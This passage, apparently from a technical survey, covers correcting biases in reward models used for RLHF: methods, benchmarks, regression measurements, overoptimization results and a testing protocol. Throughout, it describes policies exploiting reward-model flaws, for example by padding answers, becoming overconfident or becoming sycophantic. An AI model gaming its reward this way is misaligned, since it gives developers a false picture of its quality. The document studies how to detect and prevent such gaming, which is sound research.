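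Crome's overall average was about three points higher than that of its oracle, Gemini, so it isn't simply a copy. However, the researchers gave Gemini no list of qualities when it acted as a judge. When they built the pairs around five style features, such as emojis and length, the reward model did much worse, which shows that the choice of attributes matters. This experiment didn't test whether editing one quality at a time is better than asking Gemini to label the same number of ordinary pairs, which would be the more useful comparison.

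The best evidence that Crome reduces a bias comes from 1,105 RewardBench pairs where the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. The ordinary model was right on 65.3% of them, RRM on 68.6% and Crome on 83.1%. Some of Crome's gain may again come from safety prompts, because the correct response to a dangerous request is often a short refusal. The paper doesn't report accuracy on pairs where the correct response was longer, so a new bias toward short responses could also contribute.

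### Giving paraphrases the same score

A developer can train the reward model to give similar scores to a response and a language model's paraphrase of it, instead of using better and worse versions. Srivastava and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who introduced reWordBench, for this idea. One way to implement it is to apply the squared-gap penalty described earlier to the response and its paraphrase.

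The penalty applies to on-topic responses and covers every feature that paraphrasing changes, including those nobody has named. It misses features that paraphrasing preserves, such as flattery and, usually, list formatting. Crome prompts the oracle to maintain the style when paraphrasing, so the paraphrase ties in the table above were unlikely to correct a formatting bias.

A looser paraphrase changes more style but is also more likely to change the content.

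### Searching for the model's mistakes

Adversarial training uses the reward model to find its own biases. The developer optimizes a policy against the current reward model, collects responses with unusually high scores, and asks a trusted judge which of them are bad. The developer then pairs each bad response with a better one, marking the bad one as rejected and the better one as chosen, retrains the reward model on these pairs, and repeats the search.

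OffsetBias similarly kept only wrong answers that at least one of two existing judges had failed to reject. But it used types of error chosen in advance, whereas a search can find errors nobody has thought of.

The search for flaws in the reward model has to be at least as thorough as the later policy optimization. If one response in 10,000 exploits a particular flaw, a random sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including an example, while a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. An optimized policy finds flaws more efficiently than random sampling because its training makes high-scoring responses more common. But if the policy converges on one flaw, most of the new pairs will show that flaw and the others will remain undetected.

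The new pairs are also opposed pairs, so they carry the usual risk of overcorrection. To reduce it, the developer should include good responses with the same features. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, it will approve responses it should reject.

### Learning from the worst group

A developer can also look for unnamed biases in existing pairs, by giving more weight to the ones that the reward model gets wrong. Worst-group training divides the data into groups and minimizes

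the largest average loss in any group.

Suppose one group contains the pairs that the longer response won, and the other contains the pairs that the shorter response won. If a reward model uses only length, any bonus for longer responses raises the loss in the second group, and any penalty raises the loss in the first. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the longer response wins 80% of all pairs and partly deserves to.

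The developer has to name length as a bias to form these groups. Error-based reweighting avoids that by first training an ordinary model, then giving more weight to the pairs it gets wrong. If the ordinary model has learned a shortcut, its mistakes should include many pairs where the shortcut fails.

They will also include many wrong labels, as did the pairs that were hard for a prompt-blind model, so giving them extra weight would teach the reward model many of the raters' mistakes. DORM's starting weights have the opposite effect, which protects against bad labels but can preserve a shortcut.

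The filters in RRM and Crome are a form of error-based selection applied to added pairs instead of human labels. A bread recipe is a bad answer to the router question, so a model that prefers it has almost certainly made a mistake. The exceptions are off-topic refusals and damaged rewrites, which the filter may select because the ordinary model scores them correctly.

### What each method takes for granted

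| Method | What has to be true | A bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | An artifact has the same effect on and off topic | A length bonus that applies only to relevant answers |
| Crome | The oracle can tell quality from style and edit one quality at a time | A style that the oracle mistakes for quality |
| Paraphrase consistency | Paraphrases keep the content but change the biased feature | Agreement with a user's false belief |
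| Adversarial training | The search finds what a later policy will find, and the judge recognizes it as bad | A rare flaw, or one that also fools the judge |
| Worst-group training | The groups separate pairs where the shortcut works from pairs where it fails | A shortcut unrelated to the chosen groups |
| Error-based reweighting | The first model's mistakes come from shortcuts more than from wrong labels | A shortcut that no pair in the data contradicts |

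## Measuring bias reduction and its cost in accuracy

After correcting a reward model, a developer needs to know how much bias remains and what else the model lost. Four offline measurements cover most of this. They need only a fixed set of responses, so they take much less compute than training a policy, but they can't guarantee that the correction will hold when a policy is optimized against the reward model.

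### Four measurements

The most direct one is the score gap on rewritten pairs that were not in the training data:

gap = mean of [r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)].

Sun and colleagues define formatting bias using pairs of formatted and plain-text versions of the same content. They used pattern matching to check that the plain-text versions contained no markup, then read 50 random pairs and found no change in content. With a sample that small, the content could still differ in up to about 6% of all the pairs.

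Gaps of +1 and −1 cancel out to a mean of zero, so the developer should also report the average absolute gap. Computing the same average for neutral paraphrases shows how much of it comes from rewriting in general. Checking a small tolerance requires a large sample. If gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 pairs determine the mean only to within about ±0.1. Checking the tolerance of 0.02 suggested earlier for padding would take about 2,500 pairs.

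Next, the developer splits ordinary preference pairs by whether the feature agrees with the label:

A₊ = accuracy on pairs where the chosen response has more of the feature

A₋ = accuracy on pairs where it has less

balanced accuracy = (A₊ + A₋) / 2.

Features overlap, so the developer should also estimate the model's reliance on several of them at once. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length and 0.5 with the number of bullets, and length and bullets have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The developer fits

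score = a + g₁ × length + g₂ × bullets + remainder.

In standard-deviation units, g₁ = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0 and g₂ = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5. Long responses score higher here only because they contain more bullets. For any number of features, Lamparth and colleagues write the coefficients as

g = [mean(φφᵀ)]⁻¹ × mean(φr),

where φ is the vector of a response's features and r is its score. The developer should first subtract each prompt's average from the scores and features.

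These coefficients describe the model on one set of responses and may differ on another. They measure associations, so the coefficient for a feature that correlates with quality also reflects quality unless the regression includes a measure of quality. If a correction subtracts the fitted length term, refitting the regression on the same responses always gives a length coefficient of zero, so the developer needs to test the correction on new responses.

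Finally, the developer compares the spread of the scores:

scale ratio = standard deviation after correction / standard deviation before.

Accuracy stays the same when all the scores are rescaled, but halving every score has the same effect on the optimized policy as doubling β. The ratio also shows whether the score gap has narrowed only because all the scores have moved closer together.

### When lower accuracy is an improvement

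Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in 700 of 1,000 test pairs, and a developer tries two corrections.

| Reward model | Longer response chosen (700) | Shorter response chosen (300) | Headline accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 95% | 50% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| Correction A | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Correction B | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Correction A gets 105 fewer pairs right where the longer response was chosen and 90 more right where the shorter one was. Overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, at most about one standard error, while accuracy on the 300 pairs where the shorter response was chosen rises by 30 points.

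Whether this is an improvement depends on which comparisons the model will score. The uncorrected model is more accurate overall only if the longer response is better in more than two-thirds of pairs. That may be true of the test set, but a policy that learns to pad its answers will produce many long responses that are no better than short ones, in which case the corrected model is more accurate.

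Correction B also makes the two accuracies equal, but it removes information about quality. We can estimate how much if we assume that the score difference between the better and the worse response consists of a quality signal, a constant length bonus and normally distributed noise. Accuracies of 95% and 50% correspond to 1.64 and 0 standard deviations of the noise. Half their sum, 0.82, is the quality signal, and half their difference, also 0.82, is the bonus. Removing only the bonus would leave an accuracy of 79% on both kinds of pair, which is close to the result of correction A. Correction B's accuracy of 70% corresponds to a signal of 0.52, so it removed more than a third of the quality signal. For example, the model may no longer penalize missing steps, because it learned to ignore everything that makes a response longer.

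The equal-length pairs recommended earlier for testing a bias expert provide a check that doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Correlations across prompts and within them

Removing the correlation between score and length across all responses can introduce a bias against length. In this invented example, the developer fits one straight line to all four scores and subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens, the slope of that line.

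| Prompt | Tokens | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Trivia question | 200 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Legal question | 300 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Legal question | 400 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The correction reduces the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.93 to zero. But the longer answer to each question went from scoring 0.2 higher than the shorter one to scoring 0.8 lower. This happened because the correction subtracted the overall slope of score on length, and most of that slope came from legal questions having longer answers and higher scores than trivia questions.

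A bias in the original direction can also remain. If the four scores were 1, 3, 0 and 2, the pooled correlation would again be zero, even though the longer answer to each question would score 2 points higher.

To measure the correlation within prompts, the developer samples many responses to each prompt (Lamparth and colleagues used 64), calculates the correlation for each prompt, and averages the results. Positive and negative correlations can cancel out in that average, so the developer should also report the average absolute value of the correlations.

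### RM-Bench: errors in a better style

In RM-Bench, the benchmark of crossed pairs described earlier, the good and bad responses mostly come from the same language model, GPT-4o, so a reward model can't choose the right answer by recognizing a stronger writer. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 1,327 examples in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors, which human annotators verified. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and checked them against known answers or unit tests. GPT-4o then made a plain version of each response by removing the Markdown, and a short version by summarizing it.

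Low accuracy on the Hard comparisons shows that a model prefers richer style strongly enough to overlook errors. However, it doesn't show how much of that preference is for length and how much is for formatting. The correct safety responses average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, a much larger difference than removing Markdown alone should cause.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
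|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024 test) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first model had the highest average score in 2024. SOLAR did much better on Hard comparisons, but it was less accurate on Easy ones than on Hard ones, so it probably preferred plainer responses. Hard accuracy therefore means little without Easy and Normal accuracy.

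The newer Skywork models, whose results Wang and colleagues reproduce, have improved on all three measures. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen version still has a 22-point gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, compared with 42 points for the 2024 leader. The best current models score above 90% overall. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8% and its own method, a generative judge based on Qwen3.5-27B, at 91.5%.

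Even so, a high score doesn't rule out biases that the benchmark doesn't cover. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same Skywork-Llama model by Wang and colleagues (not the team behind patterning), who rewrote responses without changing their length. The reward model favored 10 of 17 tested attributes that a strong language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

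### RewardBench 2: four responses and a test of ties

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested broader abilities with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six subsets, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The labels come from different sources:

- In factuality, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.
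- In precise instruction following, programs checked constraints such as avoiding a particular letter.
- In mathematics, the researchers combined majority voting with manual checks.
- In safety, they used rubrics and checked every example by hand.
- In focus, they generated the bad responses from altered prompts, so those responses miss the original request.

The sixth subset, Ties, is the most useful for debiasing. It contains 102 questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score depends on whether the model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model with a strong arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" therefore loses points. But the answers in Ties don't differ systematically in length or formatting, and the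 other subsets don't control for style, so a high overall score is weak evidence about any particular style bias.

Skill-RM scores 85.0% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1%, and its weakest subset is precise instruction following, at 66.3%. Both benchmarks remain in use, including in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), but papers don't always calculate the average the same way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset because it doesn't fit the paper's setup. That choice can change a ranking. LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 80.5% to 78.4% when Ties is included, but loses by 78.5% to 79.5% when it isn't.

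Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. Its link with PPO results was much weaker. Liu and colleagues claim a strong correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, but their estimate is 0.55 (p = 0.07), based on only four reward models.

### reWordBench: the same pair, altered

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to examples from the original RewardBench. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos and paraphrases, or target code, mathematics or safety. The measure is

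accuracy drop = accuracy on the original pairs − accuracy on the transformed pairs.

In every RewardBench mathematics example, the correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%.

Most of the other transformations change both responses in the same way, so a constant bonus for the added feature cancels out. reWordBench is therefore better at detecting brittle judgments than a steady preference for length or bullets. The noisier transformations can also change the meaning, in which case a different verdict may be correct.

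The drop in accuracy from original to transformed examples can shrink even when a model gets worse on both. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, its drop on safety examples shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but its accuracy fell on both the original examples (84.6% to 78.9%) and the transformed ones (75.3% to 73.1%). Chat examples showed a real improvement, with accuracy on transformed pairs rising from 78.3% to 82.6%, though accuracy on the originals fell by 3.1 points.

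Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top reward models of early 2025 and found substantial drops for both classifiers and generative judges. Those results predate the Skywork-V2 models, so they don't show how robust the current leaders are.

### When the test repeats the training data's mistakes

If the same language model rewrites both the training and the test pairs, a reward model can pass the bias test by learning how that rewriter edits. Suppose the score gap falls from 0.60 to 0.02 on GPT-4o's rewrites, but only to 0.35 on pairs that people edited. Most of the bias remains, but the test on GPT-4o's rewrites does not detect it. The developer should use a second rewriter or human editors for the test pairs. A short script can remove Markdown without a language model.

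Testing on changes that were absent from training also helps. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, yet the accuracy drop on chat examples under all the other transformations shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points. This is better evidence of general robustness than a result on more paraphrases would be.

Biased labels can also make a successful correction look like a failure. Suppose that in 100 of the 700 pairs (out of 1,000) where judges chose the longer response, the shorter one was really better. The uncorrected model still favors the longer response in 95% of those 100 pairs, so it agrees with the judges 95% of the time. A corrected model that identifies the truly better response 80% of the time on every kind of pair would agree with them in only 20%.

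| Reward model | Accuracy by the judges' labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| Corrected | 74.0% | 80.0% |

Splitting the pairs by length doesn't solve this. The corrected model scores 71% where judges chose the longer response and 80% where they chose the shorter one, so it looks biased against length when it isn't. The developer needs reviewers who check the content. To find out which of two models is more accurate, these reviewers only have to relabel the pairs on which the models disagree, because on all other pairs both models are right or both are wrong.

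### A reporting table

Researchers presenting a method, or developers, could fill in the table below for each correction. In the accompanying text, they should name the target feature and the tolerance, and state who wrote the test rewrites, who verified the labels, and how many training runs the figures cover. Each figure needs a confidence interval and the number of pairs or prompts it was calculated from.

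| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score gap on unseen rewrites, in points and in standard deviations | | |
| Average size of the gap, for rewrites and for neutral paraphrases | | |
| Accuracy where the feature agrees with the verified label (A₊) | | |
| Accuracy where the feature opposes the verified label (A₋) | | |
| Balanced accuracy and headline accuracy | | |
| Accuracy on pairs matched on the feature, such as equal-length pairs | | |
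| Regression coefficients for length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy | | |
| Correlation of score with the feature, pooled and within prompts | | |
| Standard deviation of scores on a fixed set of responses | | |
| RM-Bench: Easy, Normal and Hard | | |
| RewardBench 2: all six subsets, including Ties | | |
| reWordBench: accuracy on original and transformed pairs | | |

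## Testing the corrected model under policy optimization

Policy optimization favors whatever the reward model scores highest, and it can produce kinds of response that the offline test set lacks. Suppose a developer corrects a length bias using responses of 100 to 400 tokens, and the corrected model slightly over-rewards short answers. A policy trained on it may start writing answers of 20 tokens, a length at which the correction hasn't been tested and the scores could be badly wrong.

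Good offline scores don't guarantee a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also cite Malik and colleagues, who observed that a high score may not lead to good PPO results when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

### When reward rises and quality falls

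Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the typical pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As optimization got stronger, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Past the peak, the policy gained reward mainly by exploiting the smaller model's errors.

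The usual measure of optimization strength is the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-N sampling, it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and only 3.2 nats for N = 64.

One early remedy was to combine the scores of several reward models. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models but keeps the ones they share. Suppose four reward models each give long answers a bonus of 0.2 and make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging their scores halves that standard deviation to 0.2 but leaves the length bonus unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same preference data tend to learn the same biases, so an ensemble can't replace debiasing.

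### RRM from best-of-8 to best-of-64

Liu and colleagues tested RRM with best-of-N selection and DPO, using Gemma-2-9b-it as the starting policy. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. The length-controlled rate estimates the win rate if both models' responses were equally long.

| Reward model and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
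|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best-of-8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM, best-of-8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, best-of-64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best-of-64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Between N = 8 and N = 64, the length-controlled win rate rose by 15.1 points with RRM and by 3.7 with the ordinary model. This is encouraging, because a larger sample should help less when the reward model has exploitable errors. At N = 64, however, RRM's advantage is 22.3 points with the length adjustment and only 5.4 without it. Some adjustment is reasonable, since judges often favor longer answers, but the size of RRM's advantage depends heavily on a statistical estimate of how much the judge favored length.

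For DPO, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. RRM's policy had a length-controlled win rate 4.2 points above that of ODIN's policy. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades two-turn conversations out of 10, ODIN's policy scored 8.39, RRM's 8.31, and the ordinary reward model's 7.27. Both corrected reward models produced clearly better policies than the ordinary one, but these results don't establish that RRM is better than ODIN.

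Liu and colleagues chose DPO because it made the evaluation more stable. DPO is also a milder test than PPO or GRPO, because the reward model labels responses from the starting policy once. It doesn't score new responses as the policy changes, so training can't keep pushing the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

In the planted-phrase test described earlier, Liu and colleagues added the phrase at random to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the sampled responses. If the phrase doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the model should select responses containing it at the same rate. Even at 5%, a set of 64 responses almost always includes at least one with the phrase, so a reward model that scores the phrase much higher would select such a response for nearly every prompt. The phrase affected RRM less than the ordinary model, but the test used only best-of-N selection and did not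 train a policy.

### Crome from best-of-4 to best-of-32

Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-IT to generate N responses to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts. For each prompt, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and GPT-4 compared the selections. The last column is calculated from the wins and losses against RRM.

| N | Crome vs. ordinary model, wins and losses | Crome vs. RRM, wins and losses | Ties with RRM | Crome's share of decided comparisons with RRM |
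|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1%, 13.9% | 28.0%, 14.1% | 57.8% | 66% |
| 8 | 34.3%, 17.2% | 34.4%, 17.2% | 48.5% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9%, 20.5% | 41.1%, 20.4% | 38.5% | 67% |
| 32 | 44.8%, 21.9% | 45.5%, 22.0% | 32.5% | 67% |

Crome's lead over RRM grew from 14 to 23 points because ties became less common; Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every N. Srivastava and colleagues take the consistent gains as evidence that Crome resists rare spurious features, which are more likely to appear in a large sample. But ties would become less common even if larger samples contained no new spurious features, because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response from 32 candidates than from 4.

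RRM also did no better against Crome than the ordinary model did, which is surprising because RRM had made large gains on AlpacaEval 2. The two papers used different training data and prompts. Neither set of comparisons with Crome shows whether absolute quality had peaked.

Two further tests are more informative. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, harmful prompts succeeded less often when Crome selected the responses, and its advantage grew with N. The refusal rate for harmless requests stayed similar. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Crome also led consistently across values of N. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence because the problems have known answers, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

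Best-of-32 moves a policy by at most 2.5 nats, so Crome's results cover only fairly weak optimization. *Beyond Reward Hacking* and *Loose lips sink ships* used PPO, but they mainly measured win rates and the biases they were correcting, which can miss a different bias introduced by the correction.

### Possible results of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy optimized on the original reward with one optimized on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average level of any other spurious feature changed.

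| Change in true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

For example, a length correction that makes answers more accurate but also more flattering is a contaminated success. In an ordinary evaluation, it would easily look like a complete success, because quality did improve.

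A correction can also change category depending on which responses the developer used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues call this audit-distribution sensitivity and demonstrate it in a simulation where the reward depends nonlinearly on a feature. They used the same reward model and reference policy with two sets of responses. With the first set, the estimated coefficient on the feature was 1.0, and subtracting the feature's estimated effect lowered true reward by 0.10. With the second, the coefficient was −1.4, and the same procedure raised true reward by 0.14.

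### Four policies with the same offline scores

The paper's main theorem shows that no offline score can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows every test response's true quality. The proof is a small example. (The version below gives the features names and reverses one correlation.)

Suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and a level of correctness, all in standard-deviation units. True quality is correctness alone, but the reward model's score is

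length + confidence + correctness.

The correction subtracts length. It looks perfect on the offline test set because the three features are uncorrelated there, but length may be correlated with the other two in the reference policy's responses.

Optimization multiplies the probability of each response by exp(score/β) and rescales. If the features are normally distributed, this moves their averages without changing their spread. Rewarding length raises the average of any feature correlated with length, by the correlation divided by β. When the correction removes the reward for length, the policy loses that increase:

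change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)/β

change in correctness = −(correlation of length and correctness)/β.

The table applies these formulas to four reference policies at β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
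| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their offline scores are identical. Only the reference policy differs. The developer can't tell which row applies without looking at that policy's responses.

This proves that offline tests can fail, but not how often. The proof also assumes that the test responses come from a source other than the reference policy. If the developer instead samples them from the reference policy and knows β, weighting each response by exp(score/β) estimates the optimized policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely writes. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one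 point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few samples can determine the estimate.

The example also shows a weakness in the term "bias substitution". In the third row, correctness falls because it is correlated with length, and it would fall just as much if confidence stayed the same, so the classification doesn't show that the second bias caused the harm. The classification also counts a change in that bias in either direction. In the original proof, length and the other spurious feature are positively correlated, so the correction reduces the other bias, yet the third case still counts as substitution.

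### What is enough to tell them apart

A second theorem states that the developer can classify a correction correctly after measuring both optimized policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the categories consist of exactly those measurements. The theorem assumes that:

- the developer knows the true quality of responses and has a list of the spurious features;
- scores and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses;
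- no feature is an exact linear combination of the others;
- each feature can vary while the others stay fixed.

The last assumption is only approximately true for text. A 10-token answer can't contain 20 bullet points, so the number of bullets can't vary freely at a fixed length. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, since a developer who knew the true quality of every response wouldn't need a learned reward model. In practice, developers can use the theorem to identify what to approximate, which is quality and off-target drift on the responses of optimized policies.

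The same approach works for DPO. A DPO policy is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref), so the developer can skip the explicit reward model and compare a policy trained on the original pairs with one trained on the corrected pairs.

### A length penalty in GRPO

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps. The reward was

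Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's score − λ × tokens/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. The table compares the two extremes.

| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

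The AUROC is the probability that the policy's stated confidence is higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Its fall means stated confidence became less useful for spotting errors. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

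It is less clear how the length penalty raised confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimization shifted from length to confidence, which reward models tend to favor. But hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model were indifferent to confidence. Also subtracting a fitted confidence term from the reward would help separate these explanations. If confidence still rose, the length penalty's direct effect on hedges would be the more likely cause.

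The drop in accuracy is also much larger than the rise in confidence and may have a simpler explanation. The penalty applies to useful facts as much as to repeated sentences, so the policy may have cut text that helped it answer. The drop would then be ordinary overcorrection that happened alongside the change in confidence. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm that measuring length doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show that the new confidence bias caused the wrong answers.

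A length penalty could plausibly increase sycophancy too. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for model and prompt. The models' separate yes-or-no verdicts were not reliably linked to the length of their open-ended responses. In the GRPO runs, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy switched its answer to please the user. A correlation between two features is a reason to measure both, but correcting one may not change the other.

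### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two corrections for already trained reward models, using best-of-N selection with five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. As mentioned earlier, this method nearly eliminated the overall correlation with length but not the correlation within prompts. After the correction, the four newer reward models favored shorter responses to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K, all five favored longer responses, and the four newer ones had stronger length correlations than before.

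The correction had mixed effects on quality. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of the losses were too large to be explained by sampling noise, even though the correction seemed to have worked, judging by the overall correlation.

The other method, from Fein and colleagues, deletes a length direction from the final hidden state. It improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth. Neither retest measured changes in confidence or sycophancy, so it is unknown whether the failures were due to overcorrection or substitution.

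The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning.

| Evidence about the optimized policy | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but the work did not report the required off-target changes | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in quality | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the decline appeared only in the retests above. None of the 30 works measured the optimized policy's confidence. The published evidence therefore can't rule out a side effect, though this doesn't mean that the corrections failed. The standard is also demanding because it requires a full list of spurious features, and most of these works predate the proposal.

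All the new experiments either applied a penalty during policy training or edited a finished reward model. None retrained a reward model on tie pairs, reweighted data or counterfactual rewrites. Retraining might do less harm, because the model could learn to ignore padding while still rewarding useful detail, which a fixed penalty per token can't do. But it could also change the reward less predictably than subtracting a penalty does. The theorem gives no reason to skip testing retrained models, but the GRPO results don't show how often they would fail.

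### A protocol for testing the policy

A developer can test a corrected reward model with the steps below. The first two are based on recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues, and the numerical settings are illustrative.

1. Choose two reference policies from different model families, because a correction that works with one may fail with another.
2. Compare the spread of the original and corrected scores on the same responses, and rescale the corrected scores to match. Otherwise, smaller scores would act like a higher β and the policy would change less, which could look like a successful correction.
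3. Optimize each policy against the original and the corrected reward model, with the same prompts and several random seeds.
4. Increase the strength gradually. Start with best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64, then run PPO or GRPO and save checkpoints at regular KL distances.
5. At each checkpoint, take the measurements below and compare the two policies at equal KL.

| What to track | How to measure it | When to stop and investigate |
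|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accuracy on 5,000 open-ended questions with known answers | Accuracy is at least 2 points below its earlier peak at two checkpoints in a row |
| Human preference | Blind comparisons of responses of similar length, after reviewers check the content | The corrected policy loses significantly more often than it wins |
| Length | Tokens per response, and the share that reviewers mark as padding | Responses get shorter but the share of padding does not fall |
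| Confidence | Average stated probability of being right, minus actual accuracy | The gap grows by 3 points more than with the original reward model |
| Sycophancy | How often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees | The rate rises by 3 points more than with the original reward model |

The quality measure has to be independent of the reward model. Another reward model trained on the same preference data may share its biases, and a language-model judge may give higher scores to the same style. Questions with known answers avoid this problem but don't cover tone or usefulness, so the protocol also needs human comparisons. The questions should be open-ended, since MMLU scores didn't show the decline in the GRPO runs.

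With 5,000 questions per policy, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 2 points in accuracy. Variation between training runs adds to this, so the developer should repeat any run that triggers an alarm. If four independent measurements each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm about 19% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms about side effects because they consider missing a substitution worse. A detector such as InfoRM's, which looks for unusual compressed representations, could provide another warning but can't replace the quality measurements.

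If quality falls, the developer should return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the run with a weaker correction, such as fewer tie pairs or a penalty a quarter or half the original size. If quality falls at every strength, the correction needs a narrower target. If quality holds but confidence or sycophancy rises, the developer can add that feature to the correction and run the whole test again.

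Passing the protocol rules out side effects only in the features it tracks. None of the checks in the table would have detected OpenAI's goblins, for example. The developer should also compare how often words and phrases appear in each policy's responses before and after optimization, and have reviewers read the responses with the largest increase in reward.
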